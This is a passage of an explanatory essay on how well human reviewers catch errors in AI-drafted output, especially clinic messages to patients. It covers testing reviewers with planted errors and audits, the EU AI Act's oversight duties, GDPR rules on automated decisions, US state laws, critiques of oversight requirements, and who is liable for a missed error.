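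Software can also highlight what a reviewer should look at. Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore it. A biased system can base a wrong prediction on the right part of the image, so highlighting that part may not reveal the error.

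The software could highlight every statement about the patient that it can't match to an entry in the record. An invented vaccination would then stand out even if the chatbot had given it a high confidence score. This would be safer than highlighting the sentences with the lowest scores, because reviewers might then skim the rest, including any errors with high scores.

### Testing the reviewers

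A clinic that tries any of these changes can estimate how many errors its doctors still miss by planting known errors, as in the bonus scheme described earlier, and counting how many the doctors catch. A precise estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. A doctor who catches 5 of 15 could have a true detection rate from about 12% to 62%. If 20 doctors see 15 each and catch 100 of the 300, the clinic knows their average detection rate to within about five percentage points, but still knows little about any one doctor.

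The planted errors should include both omissions and false statements about the record. The test should also include correct drafts that look odd. Without them, doctors could get a perfect score by objecting to everything, as some of the restaurant checkers nearly did.

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of, but an audit of approved drafts can find others. Suppose doctors correct seven errors in a week's 1,000 drafts, and auditors then find four more in a random sample of 300 approved drafts. This suggests that the doctors missed about 13 errors in total and caught about a third. Because the auditors found only four errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 66%. Ten weeks of the same results would narrow the range to about 28–42%.

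Auditors will approve the same mistakes as the reviewers unless they have more time or better evidence. The Mayo Clinic study is a good model because two physicians judged each answer without seeing each other's verdicts. Careful audits matter most when only a sample of cases is checked instead of every one, as in the last stage of Utah's acne pilot.

Limiting workload gives reviewers time to check each draft against the record. A 150-word draft takes about 40 seconds to read. If opening the record takes another minute, a doctor can check about 36 drafts an hour, and a clinic could cap approvals at that number. It could also search its logs for drafts approved within five seconds. At 36 an hour, 1,000 drafts take nearly 28 hours of a doctor's time, which is expensive. The evidence for a cap is also indirect, such as the finding that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their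 attention.

Requiring people to click "approve" takes much less effort, but it doesn't ensure that they check anything. Islam and colleagues built a system for reviewing research literature that stops at key stages until the user approves the result. After 63 people had used it for about 15 minutes, 35% still reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. Those who expected it to save them more time tended to trust it more, though the link was weak. The survey measured attitudes, not missed errors, but Islam and colleagues sensibly recommend that designers decide how much checking each approval requires. For a draft that mentions a vaccination, for instance, the "approve" button could stay inactive until the doctor has opened the vaccination record.

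### What should a clinic try first?

| Change | Best test | Reviewer's time | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light and accuracy note | 72 physicians, randomised: 7.6 points higher | A few extra seconds | Errors the rating models share |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 101 radiologists, randomised: 7.2 points above a single diagnosis | Reading about 190 words instead of 63 | Errors the reviewer can't judge |
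| Second model reads first | 1,285 real exchanges: caught 90% of errors, flagged 5% of correct answers | Large saving if people read only flagged drafts | Shared errors and gaps in its guidance |
| People see only doubtful cases | Online experiment: 1.6 points above AI alone | Large saving | Confident errors |
| Answering first | 48 physicians and students: no benefit | From seconds to the whole task | Errors that make reviewers doubt themselves |
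| Passages instead of explanations | 80 people online: 54% right instead of 35% when the AI was wrong | 1.5 extra minutes per claim | Facts missing from the passages |
| Planted errors and audits | Mostly theory and image-search experiments | Depends on the sample | Most errors outside the sample |
| Workload limit | Indirect evidence only | More staff hours | Errors the reviewer can't recognise |

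The traffic light and step-by-step reasoning have the strongest evidence, because randomised experiments with doctors found that they improved diagnoses. A second model with access to the patient's record looks more promising for the time it takes, although the Mayo Clinic study didn't test whether it makes patients safer. Of the changes that researchers have tested directly, answering first has the weakest case.

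Combining a traffic light, a second model and a filter for doubtful cases would help less than it might seem, because all three usually depend on low model confidence. They would all miss an error that every model makes with high confidence. It is better to combine one of them with a check that works even when the models' confidence is high.

For example, the clinic could have a second model read all 1,000 drafts each week, and have doctors spend three minutes on each of the 71 it flags and on 100 others chosen at random. This would take about eight and a half hours, half as long as giving every draft one minute. If the second model did as well as the Mayo Clinic's and doctors caught 70% of the errors they saw, about seven of the 20 errors would reach patients instead of 13. Checking the random drafts would catch almost no extra errors each week, but over a year those drafts would contain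 about 11 errors the second model had missed. If most of those were invented vaccinations, the clinic would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

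## What does the law ask of a reviewer, and who answers for missed errors?

Laws that require human review mostly set requirements for the reviewer, who must be competent and able to overrule the software. The European Union's AI Act has unusually detailed rules of this kind, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation might therefore comply while its reviewers miss most errors. If one of those errors harms somebody, the record will show that the reviewer approved the answer.

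### What the AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, from deployers, the organisations that use it. Article 14 covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, and most of its requirements apply to providers. The table summarises the European Commission's *Article 14*, with exam-marking software as an invented example.

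| Paragraph | Requirement | For software that marks exams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Teachers can see and change each mark before students do |
| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | The provider plans for a tired teacher who approves everything |
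| 3 | Oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds it in, specifies what the deployer should do, or both | The software highlights the evidence for each mark, and the manual tells schools to re-mark a sample |
| 4 | The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system | Teachers learn where the software tends to err, and can reject a mark or switch the software off |
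| 5 | Two competent people must confirm each match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work | Does not apply |

This law is one of the few that mention automation bias, but it only requires the provider to enable people "to remain aware" of it. A page in the manual might be enough. Awareness is weak protection, since even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial did much worse when given flawed advice. A court could demand more based on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, because a review that misses two thirds of errors is hardly effective.

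The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer, such as a school or benefits office, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. The article doesn't mention review time, though a deployer would struggle to argue that a reviewer with ten seconds for each output has the necessary support.

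McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the human in the loop is or how to do the job. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, some teams asked to document their oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

In 2026 the EU also relaxed a training duty that covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to support its development but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

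### Which uses are high-risk?

Whether a chatbot is classified as high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they give many examples. The examples below come from the Commission's web pages *Education and vocational training*, *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Essential Services*.

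| Setting | High-risk | Outside the category, or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Software that proposes marks counting towards a final grade; a learning assistant whose reports teachers use for grading | A language app that students choose to use; a university chatbot that explains admission requirements |
| Courts | Software that drafts judgments, or picks precedents for a judge from the facts of a case | A court website's chatbot that explains deadlines; software that transcribes hearings |
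| Public services | Software that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit; a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim | A chatbot that looks up facts such as an applicant's age; software that summarises medical reports for the official deciding a claim |
| Elections | A chatbot that tries to win votes for a candidate | A neutral chatbot that tells voters where and when to vote |

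The European Commission says a provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a human to review the output. But review helps a provider claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. The software that summarises medical reports is exempt partly because the official must review the relevant information in them before deciding.

That exemption looks too generous. In the invented asylum case, the summary left out the explanation on page 38, and the official saw a contradiction that wasn't there. An official deciding a sickness claim could make the same mistake. Because the summarising software is exempt, its provider doesn't have to meet Article 14. The law relies on the official to read the reports but doesn't require the provider to make that easier, for instance by including page references.

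General-purpose chatbots can be high-risk too. If a provider markets a chatbot for every kind of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A school that sets up an ordinary chatbot to mark final exams changes the chatbot's purpose and may therefore become a provider itself, with duties that few schools could carry out.

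Software that drafts replies to patients is not among the listed uses, but it could still be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It took effect six days before that date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, and by October 2026 only one had appeared. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make some older systems comply.

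### Review instead of a warning

Since August 2026, anyone in the EU who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that it is AI-generated. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* sets out an exception for text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided that someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's draft guidelines interpret this exception narrowly, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*.

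California's AB 3030 sets a similar rule for clinics. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. The physicians in Biro's study sent two thirds of the flawed drafts with the error still in them, and under this rule all of those messages could have gone out without a notice. A patient who knew that software had written the sentence about her vaccination might have checked it herself.

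### When does a signature make a decision human?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

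Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement in a decision counts only if it is meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Otherwise, any office could avoid the rule on automated decisions by having an official approve each one with a single click. British law now has a similar test, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and it covers the Home Office.

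The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. A woman who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied in general terms and said that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. Without this ruling, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, and the bank could have said it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

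So a signature makes a decision human only if the person signing examined the case and could realistically have decided otherwise. Suppose a benefits official has approved all 1,000 of the recommendations that a piece of software made. This doesn't prove that the official never looked, because the software may have been right every time. But if an independent check shows that 2% of its recommendations are wrong, and the official catches a third of errors, the chance of overruling none is

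(1 − 0.02 × 1/3)^1000

or about 0.1%. After only 50 cases, it would be 72%. A regulator therefore needs a long record and a separate estimate of the error rate, as well as logs that show whether the official opened the files.

Even a record full of changes may not prove that a person reviewed the answers. McClune recounts a report that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

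Two US state laws are more specific about what a professional must do. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must decide whether the care is necessary, after reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

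That list of evidence gives the law some force. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor working at that speed could sign every decision without having time to read a clinical history.

Since August 2025, Illinois has required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation that AI generates, and has barred AI from making therapeutic decisions independently. The law doesn't list what the professional has to look at, so it would be harder to show that a hurried approval broke it.

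### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that such rules can do more harm than good.

1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms on condition that people oversee them, which includes noticing errors and knowing when to overrule.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice and reject good advice.
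3. Requiring oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's faults largely in place.
4. It also makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to justify or abandon.
5. When a tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be overseeing it.

Step 2 is well supported as a description of what usually happens, but too strong if it means people can't learn or be helped to do better. Spitzer's radiologists rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in two of the three formats. How well reviewers do depends heavily on working conditions. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions leave examiners fewer hours per application. Promoted examiners then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

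Step 4 is harder to establish. People feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, and In-Mind calls the AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" for requiring oversight despite little evidence that oversight reduces risk. But Green's conclusion depends on what an agency would do without the requirement. If it would drop the tool, the requirement has done harm. If it would use the tool with nobody checking, even a reviewer who catches a third of the errors is an improvement.

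Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The Home Office's asylum summaries would probably have failed this test, since officials in the pilot saw only summaries that specialists had already checked.

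Proof obtained before adoption can also go out of date. Naito's theoretical model compares the time reviews require with the time reviewers have. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the point at which reviewers fall behind by only 2.6 years. A court that tested its clerks in 2026 would need to test them again as the number of filings grew.

### The moral crumple zone

The last step in Green's argument describes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and its makers. The blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest, even if that person had little control.

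In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had blamed the driver's inattention, but they had also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against the complacency that automation causes.

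The driver was at fault, but Elish's idea still applies if only the driver is blamed. A company that loses only a driver has little reason to change the job that made inattention likely.

### What a named reviewer is good for

Defenders of human review can reply that it also serves purposes besides catching errors, such as letting people contest decisions. A man whose asylum claim fails needs someone who can hear him explain that the police arrested him twice. In-Mind lists this kind of contestability, along with transparency, among the benefits that the AI Act neglects. This is a good reply only if the official has time to listen and can reopen the case, since otherwise the man just has the name of someone to write to.

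Professionals are also already responsible for work they delegate. A lawyer who signs a junior's brief answers for it, and courts have applied the same rule to invented citations. This is fair because the lawyer could have looked up the cases. But a senior lawyer chooses the junior, learns which mistakes the junior makes and can ask where a quotation came from. A doctor who is given AI drafts may have had no say in choosing the software and may have no way to find out why it produced a particular sentence. The comparison with delegation is most convincing where the professional has real control over how the work is done.

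Lawmakers can define the duty as measured performance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A regulator could, for example, require a clinic to show that its doctors catch more than half of serious errors. If an outside body planted 100 errors, the doctors would have to catch at least 59 to show this with 95% confidence. Doctors who catch 70% of errors would almost certainly pass, while those who catch a third would almost certainly fail. The test would also need a limit on false alarms, and outsiders would have to write the errors, since a clinic could pass easily by planting obvious ones.

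This reply accepts most of Green's argument. It keeps the human reviewer but makes the institution prove that the review works.

### Who answers for the vaccine sentence?

Suppose a doctor approves the draft that wrongly tells a patient she has had the hepatitis B vaccine. The patient skips the injection and later catches the disease.

In a US malpractice case, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have sent that message. The doctor could not defend it by saying that software wrote it. The clinic is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and may be liable for its own if its schedule left no time to check. The patient would probably have a harder time winning against the software company, which could argue that it had warned the doctor to review every draft.

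A new EU directive on product liability weakens that argument in Europe. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a maker can't reduce what it owes an injured person by pointing out that somebody else, such as a doctor, also failed. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect led to her infection.

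How much blame the doctor deserves depends on the conditions the clinic set for the review. If the clinic allowed two minutes for each draft, put the vaccination record one click away and has a log showing that the doctor approved the draft after four seconds, the doctor had control and didn't use it. If it allowed 30 seconds, the doctor didn't have time to read a 150-word draft, let alone open the record. The doctor could have deleted that one sentence, but couldn't have checked every draft that day. Disciplining the doctor would leave the next one with the same schedule.

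In Biro's study, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with any given error, so a doctor who is sued could also argue that most careful colleagues would have missed the error too. If the court accepted that, the patient would lose her claim against the doctor because the safeguard generally works so badly. Courts can find a whole profession's usual practice careless, but they seldom do so in medicine. A measured duty would give her a better claim, against the clinic. If the clinic's own tests had shown that its doctors caught a third of such errors and it kept sending the drafts anyway, it could hardly blame her infection on one doctor's mistake.
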